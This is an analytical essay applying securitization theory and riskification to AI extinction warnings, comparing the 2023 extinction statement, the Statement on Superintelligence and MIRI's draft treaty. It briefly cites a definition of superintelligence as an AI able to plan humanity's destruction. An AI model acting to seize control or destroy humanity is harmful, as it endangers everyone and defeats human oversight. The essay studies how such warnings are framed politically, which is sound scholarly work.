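# Securitization theory and the claim that AI threatens human existence

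## What does securitization theory say?

Securitization theory, which comes from security studies, describes how an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival, and so to justify measures that people would normally refuse. Its central claim is that this depends on what people say and what others accept, and that the size of the danger does not determine it. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in the late 1980s and the 1990s at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, so other scholars call them the Copenhagen School. Researchers have applied it mainly to migration, religion, the environment and epidemics, and some now apply it to warnings that artificial intelligence could end human life. Research on the theory is largely European. In *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson counted more than seventy articles on the subject in the European journal *Security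 Dialogue* between 1995 and the early 2020s, and none in the American journal *International Security*.

### The dispute over widening security

For most of the Cold War, security studies scholars took "security" to mean the safety of states from armed attack. During the 1980s, a growing number wanted the word to also cover poverty, human rights, migration and environmental damage. The end of the Cold War strengthened their case because the military threat behind the narrow meaning was fading. Traditionalists resisted, among them Stephen Walt, who defined security studies as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force" (quoted in Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, *‘Securitization’ revisited*, 2016).

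In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver thought the wideners should have questioned the assumptions that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He also thought some of them had widened the concept in the wrong direction. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, two peace researchers, had based security on the human needs for survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver replied that this would make anything a person might want a security problem and leave the word without content. He proposed instead that threats could come from any area of life, whether military, economic or environmental, provided they shared the features of the classic military case: urgency, a state claiming extraordinary means, and a danger that would stop the political community from dealing with anything else.

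That last mark explains why survival is so important in the theory. Wæver took the reasoning from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist of war. A state that loses a war outright can no longer decide other questions for itself, so the war comes before everything else and the state puts all it has into winning. The same logic would apply to an economic or political upheaval that could overturn a state just as thoroughly.

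Wæver doubted that the security label did much good outside war. By the end of the 1980s, for example, politicians had begun to call the environment a security issue. The label brings in central government and perhaps the armed forces, which are poorly suited to the work. It also encourages people to look for an enemy, although most environmental damage is unintended, and distracts them from their own part in it. He leaned towards Buzan's suggestion of treating the environment as an economic matter, so that producers and consumers would have to account for the cost of the harm they do.

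Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) combined this argument with Buzan's division of security into five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental). Most later work starts from their version.

### Speech acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise and creates a new obligation. Saying "I do" at a wedding and naming a ship work the same way. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts.

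Wæver treats "security" as a speech act. When a state's representative calls a development a security problem, they move it into a special category and claim a right to use whatever means will stop it. Labels such as "menacing" or "alarming" can have the same effect as the word "security", according to E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory textbook chapter.

The comparison with promising is imperfect in an important way, because an audience can ignore a call for emergency powers. Austin separated what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning or promising, from the effects of the words on listeners, such as frightening them. Wæver placed security in the first group, and in 1995 he wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. By 1998, he and his co-authors held that an issue is securitized only when an audience accepts it as such. Balzacq,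 Léonard and Ruzicka see an unresolved tension between securitization as a single act by a speaker and securitization as something that speaker and audience negotiate, which is now the usual reading.

### The components

Buzan said in Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan* that a grave threat to something a group of people values highly leads to a call for emergency measures. The theory has a name for each part of this formula.

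The securitizing actor is whoever makes the claim. This is usually someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, though the 1998 book also allows for lobbyists and pressure groups. E-IR distinguishes securitizing actors from "functional actors", such as journalists, academics and think tanks, who help shape how people see a threat but cannot move an issue out of ordinary politics by themselves.

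The referent object is the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake. It has to be something that people think has a legitimate claim to survive. In 1995 Wæver recognised only two main kinds: the state, which dies as a state if it loses its sovereignty, and a society, which fears it can no longer live as itself if it loses its identity. The 1998 book opened the list much further. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide that quotes the book throughout, mentions a form of government, a whole economy or a single industry, a religious community, an ecosystem and even one local species. (When the referent object is larger than a state, as it was for each side in the Cold War, Buzan speaks of macrosecuritization.)

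The threat must be pressing and existential, meaning it endangers the referent object's survival. An analyst can study how a claim about such a threat spreads without first deciding whether it is true.

The audience is the people whose acceptance the claim needs. Depending on the case, they may be voters, members of parliament, officials or military commanders. The concept of the audience is the least developed part of the original theory, and Wæver has conceded that the term needs a better definition.

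Exceptional measures are actions outside the normal rules, such as secrecy, emergency powers, suspended rights, and the use of force. E-IR's examples come from the American "war on terror" and include the detention camp at Guantanamo Bay, torture, and secret drone strikes. According to the chapter, these measures would probably never have existed without the framing of an emergency.

One distinction governs all the rest. A speaker who presents something as a threat to survival and demands exceptional measures has made a securitizing move. Securitization has happened only if the audience goes along. Anybody can make the move, and many moves fail. (How much acceptance is enough, and whose, is a matter of dispute.)

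Stritzel (2007) lists three "facilitating conditions" that, in the Copenhagen School's account, affect whether a securitizing move succeeds. The first is the form of the speech, which should include a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. When David Cameron, then the British prime minister, asked the House of Commons in December 2015 to approve air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria, he described a fundamental threat to security, warned against waiting any longer and offered military action as the answer. The second condition is the speaker's standing, since people listen to a head of government more readily than to a stranger. The third is what people associate with the alleged threat. Tanks massed on a border make the case easier to argue because people already connect tanks with invasion.

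Making the move is also risky. Wæver compares it to raising the stakes in a card game, because a government that declares its survival threatened turns one problem into a test of its whole authority. If the declaration fails, the government looks weaker than before. Small states therefore often avoid the language of security when they could do nothing about the threat anyway, as Wæver says Finland did in its dealings with the Soviet Union.

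### From non-political to securitized, and back

The 1998 book places every public issue on a range from non-political to politicized to securitized. Governments leave non-political issues alone, and the public does not debate them. Politicized issues are part of public policy, and people argue, bargain and legislate about them under the usual rules. People accept securitized issues as emergencies and handle them outside those rules.

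An issue's place on the range can change, and it depends on more than the harm done. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet traffic remains an everyday policy matter while terrorism has justified wars and mass surveillance since 2001. Military action does not always belong at the securitized end either. Buzan told Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada that the Danes saw sending peacekeepers to Bosnia as normal politics, part of their foreign policy. Countries can also place the same problem differently. In March 2020 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, declared his country at war with the Covid-19 virus and imposed measures unprecedented in peacetime, while Sweden, as Baele and Thomson note, avoided such language and appealed to individual responsibility.

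Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. Wæver generally preferred it, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!" In a later paper, which Baele and Thomson quote, he and a co-author gave two reasons: securitization has anti-democratic effects, because it shuts down argument and frees leaders from the usual checks, and it tends to feed conflict and escalation between states.

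The preference grew out of the Cold War, when the communist governments of Eastern Europe could treat almost any contact with the West as a threat to their survival and crack down on it. Western politicians who favoured détente, such as the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, therefore accepted the existing borders and regimes for the time being. They reasoned that governments with less to fear would have fewer excuses for repression, and that more of life could then return to ordinary politics. Wæver credits this policy with softening the regimes before 1989, when the appeal to security stopped working altogether. By his account, nobody within the ruling elites was willing to make that appeal any more.

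But an issue can stop being treated as an emergency in very different ways, and some are hardly improvements. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, found four in the research literature. People may stop discussing an issue in security terms while the larger conflict continues, as in détente. They may replace one securitized threat with another. They may resolve the original danger, so the issue becomes a normal political one. Or the issue may drop out of sight, which Hansen calls silencing. Her example, from a study of Sierra Leone after its civil war, is that women who had fought did not get the funding and attention that went to male ex-fighters. Wæver's preference was never absolute either. At the end of the 1995 essay, he allowed that securitization may at times seem necessary, and he could imagine supporting it himself if it helped keep Europe from sliding back into rivalry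 and war.

### An example: Iraq, 2002–2003

The case for invading Iraq contains every component of the theory. The main securitizing actors were the governments of George W. Bush in the United States and Tony Blair in Britain. They said the threat was Saddam Hussein's supposed chemical and biological weapons and his wish for nuclear ones. The referent objects were the two countries and their people, and more loosely the peace of the Middle East and the world. The exceptional measure was a war against a state that had not attacked either country.

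The conditions were favourable. The argument had the right form: waiting for certain proof could mean waiting until an attack, and disarming Iraq by force was the way out. The speakers had standing and could cite secret intelligence that the public could not check. The threat had strong associations, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and the attacks of September 11, 2001 were recent.

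Audiences responded differently to the case for invading Iraq. In the United States, Bush persuaded a majority of the public that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, and Congress authorised force in October 2002. To explain the British case, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka draw on Paul Roe's distinction between an audience's moral support and its formal support, such as a vote in a legislature. Blair never won the British public's moral support, but Parliament's formal support was enough for Britain to join the invasion. Many other governments rejected the case. Speaking to Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada after the invasion, Buzan called Iraq a highly contested securitization and contrasted it with the broader war on terrorism, which most Western states had accepted.

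The invading armies found no such stock of weapons. Under the theory, the American securitization still succeeded, because success means that the audience accepted the claim and the measures followed.

### The Paris School

The Copenhagen School's framework best describes events such as a speech in a legislature followed by a vote. Critics soon objected that much of security policy does not take this form, and McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, called the framework "problematically narrow". The main rival account, the Paris School, draws largely on the work of Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans. Croft lists their approach as a separate body of theory, under the name "insecuritization".

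This account focuses on security professionals: police, intelligence officers, customs and immigration officials, border guards and soldiers. They compete every working day over who understands the dangers best and who has the right remedy, but they share many habits and beliefs. What they do together, including the technology they use, can turn an issue into a security matter without any declaration of emergency. Baele and Thomson give the examples of building border fences, linking security databases to ones that agencies set up for other purposes, and founding specialist institutions. People who see a fence go up may conclude that something dangerous is on the other side.

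Migration into Europe is the standard case. Bigo argued in the 1990s that European Union institutions had come to see immigration as a security threat and to act accordingly. Later writers cited the growth of Frontex, the EU border agency, as further evidence. It is hard to identify a speech that brought this about or a moment when an audience agreed to it.

Researchers from the two schools therefore look at different evidence. For Iraq, someone following the Copenhagen School would begin with what Bush and Blair said and the votes that followed. A Paris School researcher would spend more time studying how intelligence agencies' routines produced the assessments that the two leaders relied on. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka warn against taking the labels too seriously, because many scholars study both speeches and practices. But the choice of evidence affects researchers' conclusions. Someone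 who looks only for dramatic declarations will miss an issue that officials have quietly made part of security work, and may make too much of a declaration that leaves officials' daily work unchanged.

### Two meanings of "existential"

Readers from debates about AI or the long-term future will already know the word "existential" from the phrase "existential risk". In those debates, the phrase has a fixed meaning, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

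Securitization theorists use "existential" more modestly, to describe a threat to the survival of any referent object, whatever its size. Annexation is an existential threat to a small country, and the loss of a language may be one to the community that speaks it, although humanity would survive either. Supporters of the Iraq war could make a complete securitizing move without suggesting that humanity was in danger.

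A danger can also be real without being securitized. A large enough asteroid would be an existential risk by anyone's definition. Buzan told Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada that the facts about rocks falling from space are well known, that the technology to do something about them exists, and that several industries and interest groups would gain from a campaign. Yet nobody had securitized the danger, and he said he did not know why. Calling something an existential risk describes how much humanity stands to lose. It becomes a securitizing move only when the speaker also demands exceptional measures to prevent the loss.

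## What changes when the thing to be protected is all of humanity?

The theory's standard cases concern a state or a society whose leaders say its survival is in danger. Humanity is an odd referent object because it has no government to speak for it, no legislature to vote on the claim, and no neighbours. Some scholars treat these gaps as practical obstacles to protecting everyone, while others see them as a reason to avoid the language of security at the planetary scale.

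### Macrosecuritization

Until the 2000s the Copenhagen School worked mainly on what it called the middle level of world politics, where states and other organised groups deal with one another as friends or enemies. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver asked whether they had missed something between that level and the whole planet. Their answer was macrosecuritization, or securitization on behalf of something larger than a state. Such a claim, they wrote, "relates, organises and possibly subsumes a host of other middle-level securitisations" (quoted in Rhys Lewis-Jones, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*).

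The Cold War is the classic example. Each bloc said the other endangered its whole way of life, and governments fitted local conflicts into that story, so a civil war in Angola became a front in a worldwide struggle. After 2001, Russia similarly presented its war in Chechnya as part of the "war on terror." Making this link gives a government with a local enemy new allies and a grander cause, and it brings the larger claim supporters it would not otherwise have. Buzan and Wæver compare this with theories of hegemony, in which a dominant political project has to accommodate and assist other projects to hold them together.

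A large claim can also organise smaller ones when there is no enemy. In *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, Kristensen and Mortensgaard describe how the planetary threat of climate change shapes the way people in Greenland and far away view the ice sheet. These people have come to see it as a danger to coastal communities across the world and to itself.

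Claims on behalf of all humanity have nevertheless had little success. Buzan and Wæver mention Cold War fears of nuclear annihilation and more recent fears about the environment, but in a passage Lewis-Jones quotes, they judge that the planetary level "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale". They argue that this is because groups of people easily cast one another as threats, and because securitizing actors struggle to find an audience for claims about anything much smaller or larger than such a group.

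Rivalry also helps sustain a referent object. Fear of a neighbouring state constantly reminds people who "we" are, and the neighbour's own preparations keep providing new evidence of the threat. The same holds for civilisations, if people come to think of themselves as belonging to one. Leaders can also use an enemy's words to rally their own side. George W. Bush spoke of a "crusade" once in the days after September 11 and quickly backed away from the word, but Buzan and Wæver counted at least five occasions on which Osama bin Laden cited it. Humanity has no human rival to play this role. A virus can kill many people, but it does not provide the repeated reminders of a shared identity that a rival's speeches and troop movements do.

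Lewis-Jones adds an institutional reason: no authority above the states exists to act on such a claim. Both explanations are about why people rally to one referent object more readily than another. Neither is evidence that the dangers to humanity are small. Buzan and Wæver also acknowledged that humanity might become a more attractive referent object as international circumstances changed.

### Sears's existential security

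Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wanted security policy to make that change. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a framework with the survival of humanity at its core. (He died in 2023, aged 35, shortly after finishing a dissertation on why states fail to act against threats of this kind.)

Sears's framework covers what he called anthropogenic existential threats, which are human-caused dangers that could lead to anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew him, lists them in *Nathan Sears* (2023) as nuclear weapons, biological weapons and especially engineered pandemics, environmental dangers such as climate change, and new technologies such as artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Asteroids and volcanoes are excluded because nobody causes them. At its lower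 end, the category is wider than existential risk as philosophers usually define it, because Sears would include a collapse from which people later recovered, even though humanity would have kept its long-term potential.

Sears defined security in general terms, as following a logic of protection from threats to the survival of some referent object. If security is no more than that, the object can be humanity as well as a state, and the task is to design a policy suited to protecting it. Sears thought neither of the two existing frameworks was adequate.

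One was human security, which the United Nations promoted in its 1994 *Human Development Report*. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* quotes the report as calling for a move from "territorial security" towards concerns such as food and employment. The referent object of human security is the individual. Extinction would kill every individual, but a policy built around people's daily safety gives no obvious reason to put a small chance of extinction ahead of the hunger and disease that are killing people now.

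National security has firm priorities and large budgets, but it serves one state, usually against another. Sears warned that applying this framework to existential threats could make them worse. Under nuclear deterrence, for example, each nuclear power protects itself by preparing to destroy its enemy, which endangers everyone else. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) cites a war game about an American and Chinese conflict over Taiwan. The organisers ran it fifteen times, and three runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

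Sears offered his own answers to the questions any security policy has to settle, in place of these frameworks. The referent object is humankind, and the value to protect is its survival. The main actors are states and global political institutions, so the plan does not depend on a world government. The timescale spans generations. The means are "comprehensive capabilities", mutual restraint and resilience. Restraint suggests agreements under which states refrain from building or using what endangers them all, and resilience suggests the ability to withstand a disaster and recover from it.

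This list is in tension with Sears's use of the security label. He kept the Copenhagen School's link between survival and exceptional measures, and he valued the label because it would push these dangers up the political agenda. But sustaining restraint and resilience for generations looks much more like the work of treaties, inspectors and public health departments than emergency measures.

### Hobson and Corry's reply

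Sears presented his paper remotely to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in May 2020. Belfield, who worked there, recalled much debate about the opportunities and dangers of securitization, and a draft paper disagreeing with Sears. In 2023, the journal *Global Policy* published a critique by Hobson and Corry in a section devoted to Sears's work. Its main title, *Existential security*, is the same as that of Sears's own article.

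Tom Hobson worked at the same Cambridge centre, and Olaf Corry at the University of Leeds. Hobson's post is worth knowing about because it makes the critique an argument within the field that studies human extinction. One could not easily read it as an outsider's dismissal of the subject. (It does not reveal how likely Hobson thinks any particular catastrophe is.)

The two authors credit Sears as the first in that field to introduce an explicit theory of security. Others, they say, had treated risks as hard facts and security as an obvious good. They point out that his proposal is itself a securitizing move, and they worry about what would follow if it succeeded. They neither estimate the probability of a catastrophe nor dispute anyone else's estimate. Their objections are mainly about who would decide what to do, and how.

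### Unequal exposure and responsibility

Hobson and Corry argue that people have long fought over who belongs to "humanity", even though the word sounds like a plain biological fact, and that Europeans once grouped some peoples with nature, as "savages". They think the word still hides large differences in how exposed people are to extreme risks and how much they do to produce them, as does talk of what "our" technology is doing to "us".

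The objection about exposure is weakest for extinction itself, since everybody would die. But Sears's category begins with the collapse of civilisation, where wealth and location would greatly affect who survived. Much also depends on what a writer means by the survival of humanity. Lewis-Jones, building on Sears, says that existential security "dismisses the value of human futures in which 'advanced civilisation' has collapsed". By that standard, if the survivors of a nuclear war lived as farmers and their descendants never rebuilt an industrial society, their futures would have no value. This is very close to what Hobson and Corry feared, because the thing being protected is then one way of life rather than the species.

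Sears has a better defence on responsibility. In a later paper, which Belfield describes, he asked which states have the material capacity to destroy humanity and named the United States, Russia and China. One can consistently hold that everyone is in danger and that three governments account for much of that danger. But Sears conceded the broader point in remarks from September 2020 that Belfield reproduces. He said that his own work had papered over differences in order to create "humanity", and that communities might put different threats first and want different responses.

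The objection therefore matters for deciding whose priorities count and who should pay, but it does not make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely. It could also improve estimates of how many people a partial catastrophe would kill, because an average over the whole species hides where deaths would be concentrated.

### Risks and threats

For Hobson and Corry, a threat is direct and looming, and one can trace how it would cause harm. A risk is more remote and often uncertain, and it lies in the conditions that might make some future harm possible. Corry had earlier based a separate theory, which he calls riskification, on this difference. The 2023 article argues that Sears and others in his field describe risks in security language that is reserved for threats.

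Hobson and Corry fear that security measures would have no natural limit, because the conditions for a possible disaster are everywhere and never quite disappear, whereas an army can withdraw from a border. They call this "an emerging politics of total risk-security". Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that preventing some catastrophes might take worldwide surveillance.

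The distinction is useful, but several of the dangers on Sears's list fit both categories. Nuclear arsenals are a standing condition in most years, but they were an immediate threat during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. How far off a harm is also doesn't determine how soon to act. If a remedy takes thirty years to put in place, people may have to begin long before the harm is apparent.

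The objection does weaken Sears's proposal on timescale. People put up with emergency powers partly because they expect them to end, and an emergency that lasts for generations becomes the normal way of governing. He could answer that restraint and resilience don't require such powers. But then it is unclear what the word "security" adds to his proposal besides priority, which governments can give a problem without declaring an emergency.

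This objection relates more closely to the danger itself than the others do, because it depends on how near and how certain the harm is. But calling something a risk gives little indication of its size. A remote chain of events could be more likely to end human life than an imminent invasion of one country.

### State practices at the planetary level

Sears wrote that the logic of security is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". On this view, one can replace the state with humanity and keep the rest. Hobson and Corry doubt this. They say that when Wæver set out the logic of security, he was describing how governments used the word in a particular period. From about 1940, institutions of national security replaced ministries of war, above all in the United States, and the word came to be associated there with sovereignty, necessity, exceptional powers, and a division between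 us and them. Anyone who borrows the vocabulary may also adopt the practices that came with it. At worst, they argue, making security a planetary goal means tacitly assuming a global state.

Sears did not call for one, but later work on his framework suggests that the worry is reasonable. Lewis-Jones proposes that a supranational body may have to take charge of the world's thermonuclear weapons, and thinks the United Nations Security Council is the likely candidate. However, the council's five permanent members are all nuclear powers, and each has a veto. Lewis-Jones adds that a world government with a monopoly of nuclear force may be morally mandatory. In his 2025 article, he instead argues that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as in their own national interest. That may well be realistic, but it leaves national security institutions in charge of existential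 security.

Still, the logic of security can change. Hobson and Corry themselves say that Wæver sees it as a product of history that changes slowly. The vocabulary also matters less than the measures people adopt under it. A treaty that lets rivals inspect each other's laboratories and a secret programme to get ahead of rivals could both be called existential security, but only the secret programme closely resembles Cold War national security practice.

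The objection bears indirectly on the size of the danger, because if rival security services end up carrying out the measures meant to protect humanity, doing so could add to the threat. Sears had made the same complaint about national security. He and his critics therefore agree on how protection can backfire, but they disagree about whether changing the referent object is enough to prevent it.

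### Who may speak for humanity?

Humanity cannot call for its own protection, so somebody has to do it on its behalf. Hobson and Corry draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. Whoever defines humanity and chooses how to save it would acquire that kind of power. Hobson and Corry expect the role to fall to "a global security elite" working within existing hierarchies, and they fear that a dominant group's interests would be mistaken for everyone's. They note that liberal states have often justified wars and interventions as ways of protecting human life.

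They add that the world remains divided into many unequal societies, and that any account of the common interest comes from one of them. People who claim to speak for everyone can also still compete over who gets to do so. Buzan and Wæver observed that communist states shared a universal doctrine, but each tended to regard itself as the doctrine's only true representative.

The need for an audience makes this difficulty worse. Anyone could look up how Congress and Parliament had voted on Iraq, but humanity as a whole holds no such vote. The United Nations General Assembly comes closest, but its members are governments, some of them unelected. A speaker can therefore claim humanity's backing with little risk of being proved wrong.

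This is the most serious objection, but it also applies to the governments that hold nuclear weapons. They already decide how much danger the rest of the world lives with, and most of the people exposed to that danger had no part in choosing those governments. A rule that required everyone's consent from those who warn of a catastrophe, but not from those who might cause it, would protect the people creating the danger.

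Less powerful states also speak in humanity's name. Lewis-Jones counts Mexico among the states that have already pursued existential security, for its role in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Countries without nuclear weapons invoked a common interest against the practices of the great powers, and the treaty bound only the states that chose to join.

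A self-appointed spokesperson may also be right about the danger. Doubts about someone's authority are a reason to check the claim and to limit what that person may do about it, for instance by giving a say to the people the response would burden and by letting emergency powers expire. Sears eventually took a similar position. In remarks that Belfield reproduces, he wrote that treating existential risk as a global priority "demands a truly global discussion".

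## Do warnings of extinction from AI fit the theory?

Some scholars now study warnings that AI could end human life as securitizing moves. People who give these warnings speak for humanity, the largest referent object there is. A securitizing move needs both a claim about survival and a demand for exceptional measures. Only one of three prominent warnings from 2023 and 2025 clearly has both.

### Three warnings

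On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

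In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on dangerous technologies, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and it has "strong public buy-in". They use superintelligence to mean AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

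Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues for a strong international agreement prohibiting superintelligence, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The book's website has an example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in whose preamble governments would declare their alarm at the prospect of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The drafters offer it as an illustration and admit that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

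| Component | 2023 statement | Statement on Superintelligence | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | AI scientists and heads of AI companies | Scientists, religious leaders, former officials, celebrities and members of the public | The book's authors, with wording for governments to adopt |
| Referent object | Humanity, implied by "extinction" | Humanity, but only in the introduction | "All people" and "all life on Earth" |
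| Threat | "The risk of extinction from AI" | Superintelligence, with extinction last in a list of concerns | Superintelligence, whoever builds it |
| Audience | The public and governments, by implication | The public, whose support is a condition, and governments | Governments |
| Measures | None | A prohibition | Limits on training, bans on research, inspections and, as a last resort, force |
| When the measures end | Not applicable | When both conditions hold | No date; the treaty has unlimited duration |

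The 2023 statement warns of human extinction but proposes no remedy. Its signatories asked for the risk to be made a priority, a status governments also give to schools and hospitals. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went a little further by calling for "global action" and the same level of effort that had gone into reducing the risk of nuclear war. He also thought it was not too early to set up institutions. None of this would require anyone to suspend the normal rules.

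The organisers also said they wanted to start a debate. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement should "open up discussion". In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics*, the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public regards as acceptable. Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Wæver objected that securitization closes argument down. A sceptic could answer that someone who wants emergency powers later must first persuade people to take the danger seriously. That may be true, but the statement would then only prepare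 for a securitizing move, and many campaigns for ordinary legislation begin the same way.

The Statement on Superintelligence fits the theory better than the 2023 text does in the measures it proposes, but less well in the threat it describes. The prohibition does not mention extinction. The introductory paragraph, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentions extinction at the end of a list that starts with economic obsolescence and continues through the loss of freedom, dignity and control. Someone worried only about jobs or civil liberties could therefore sign the statement sincerely.

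Whether a prohibition is exceptional is also debatable. Legislatures routinely ban products, and governments can ban weapons by ordinary treaty, as they did in Latin America. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That understates the proposal, since the signatories used the word "prohibition" and nobody knows when scientists might agree.

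The condition about public support is the strangest part from the theory's point of view. In the standard account, an audience accepts the emergency and then loses much of its say over what follows. Here the signatories want the public to be able to block the end of the measure, but not to end it without scientific agreement. The statement doesn't specify who would assess "strong" support, or in which countries. The institute published with it a poll of Americans in which 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The campaigners could therefore say that one national audience was already on their side, but the poll didn't cover other countries.

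The draft treaty leaves much less room for doubt. Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and report runs above 10^22 to a new international agency. They would move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites the agency monitors. The agency could ban research into more capable or more efficient AI, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. Inspectors might track where former AI researchers live and work. If a country went ahead anyway, other states could sabotage its computers or destroy them by military action, even if that country had never signed. The drafters justify this as pre-emptive self-defence and want states to try sanctions and similar steps first, except in an emergency.

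In the Copenhagen School's textbook examples, the exceptional measures are secrecy, surveillance and force. The drafters write these measures into rules, which is unusual because a leader who invokes national survival usually wants to escape such procedures. The agency would have a council of fifteen states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. States would have to explain each use of force publicly, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

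The drafters also give humanity something like an enemy. They define a superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and no virus or asteroid can plan. Buzan and Wæver thought that rivals hold a referent object together, so an opponent that makes plans might strengthen humanity's sense of itself more than climate change has. But this opponent does not exist yet, and until it does, every measure in the treaty falls on human beings: chip owners, researchers and foreign governments.

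### Riskification

Some scholars would put at least part of this material in a different category, riskification. Olaf Corry, who later criticised Sears's framework, proposed the term in a 2012 article about climate change because he thought securitization theory had never made clear how a threat differs from a risk. In his definition, securitization involves a plan to defend something against a threat, while riskification involves a plan "to govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (quoted in Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*).

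Threats and risks differ first in their grammar, meaning the kind of story a speaker tells. A threat comes from outside the community, often with somebody behind it, while the conditions that make up a risk may include the community's own weaknesses. The aim with a threat is to defend against it, while the aim with a risk is to manage it by making whatever is exposed to it more resilient and easier to govern. The effects also differ, because a threat can justify secrecy and unconstrained action, while a risk justifies precaution, safety margins and what Corry calls "programmes for permanent changes".

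Flood management in Dordrecht, a Dutch city on an island between rivers, is an example of riskification. The risk is permanent and there is no enemy to defeat, so officials model floods, monitor weak points and write adaptation plans. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) studied Dordrecht and three Scandinavian cities through documents and interviews. It places riskification between ordinary politics and classical securitization, as a softer form that experts tend to manage away from public view.

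They found that in all four cities, treating climate change as a technical risk had depoliticized it and pushed its wider social implications aside. A government that sees dangers everywhere may also extend exceptional controls across society without declaring an emergency. Treating an issue as a risk instead of a threat is therefore not the same as returning it to open debate.

The boundary is also less firm than it looks from the definitions. Morsut and Engen use Covid-19 lockdowns as an example of riskification, because the authorities explained the measures openly and the public saw them as legitimate. Yet Macron announced France's lockdown in the language of war, and few peacetime measures have been more exceptional. Analysts will classify the same lockdown differently depending on whether they go by openness or severity.

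Warnings about AI fit the distinction even less well, because Corry's two categories each pair a kind of danger with a kind of response. Existential threats go with exceptional measures against "external and ungovernable threatening others", and diffuse dangers go with long-term management. The 2023 signatories named an existential danger but no response. The draft treaty includes both kinds of response. For as long as it lasts, it would govern the conditions that might lead to superintelligence, such as chips, algorithms and training runs, and it would back this up with military force. Hobson and Corry's fear of security measures without a natural limit applies more to the treaty than to the other two texts.

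### A study of American texts

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), is the most detailed attempt to sort writing about AI by these two logics. They analysed twenty-five texts from the United States, which they call speech acts, in three groups: government documents, statements by scientific and technical organisations or experts, and press articles. Each text had to come through an established channel, such as an official publication, and from someone with the authority or influence to shape public debate.

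For the government group, they searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They say they also included documents with nuanced or contradictory views, to avoid picking only what suited a hypothesis. The technical group contains the 2023 extinction statement, three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (a series of meetings between scientists), and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. For the press, they chose CNN and The New York Times.

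They then labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from the theory and added others after an initial reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. The authors interpreted the counts by reading the passages in context. Threatening language and urgent calls to action indicated the logic of threat. Underlying causes, everyday dangers, the vocabulary of risk measurement and familiar kinds of regulation indicated the logic of risk.

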